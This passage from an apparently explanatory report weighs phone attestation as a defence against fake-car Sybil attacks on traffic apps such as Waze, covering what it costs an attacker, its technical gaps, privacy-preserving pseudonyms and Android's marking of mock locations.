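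This makes Sybil devices more expensive. The server that ran 1,000 virtual cars on Waze could not have produced 1,000 such statements without access to real phones. If an old phone costs 50 euros, the largest simulated attack on Ingolstadt, with up to 151 invented cars active at once, would need about 7,500 euros' worth of phones. The attacks on single drivers there, with 12 cars at most, would need 600 euros' worth or less. The service also has to recognise phones it has seen before, so that one phone can't be used to vouch for many accounts.

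Attestation also has technical gaps. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) notes that current services check software only when it loads, so later tampering can go unnoticed. *KeyDroid* (2025) adds that an attacker with full control of a phone can still use a key that he cannot copy, and that Android stores keys in software if the phone lacks hardware to protect them. A server can reject software keys, and Google can revoke the keys of compromised devices, but a strict policy also shuts out honest people with old or modified phones.

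A permanent device key would let every service recognise the same phone. *Aegon* (2026) describes a web-access system that avoids this by deriving a different pseudonym for each publisher. A traffic service could do the same, though it could still link all the trips a phone reports to it. Attestation is the only type of evidence described here that is already common in ordinary phone apps. It is not publicly known whether Google Maps or Waze requires it before counting a car.

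An attestation doesn't include the phone's position. But on an unmodified phone, Android marks positions supplied by another app, so a server that trusts the operating system can also trust that mark. The attacker then has to either take the phone to the street it reports or send it false radio signals, which is harder if the phone compares the signals it receives and checks their signatures.
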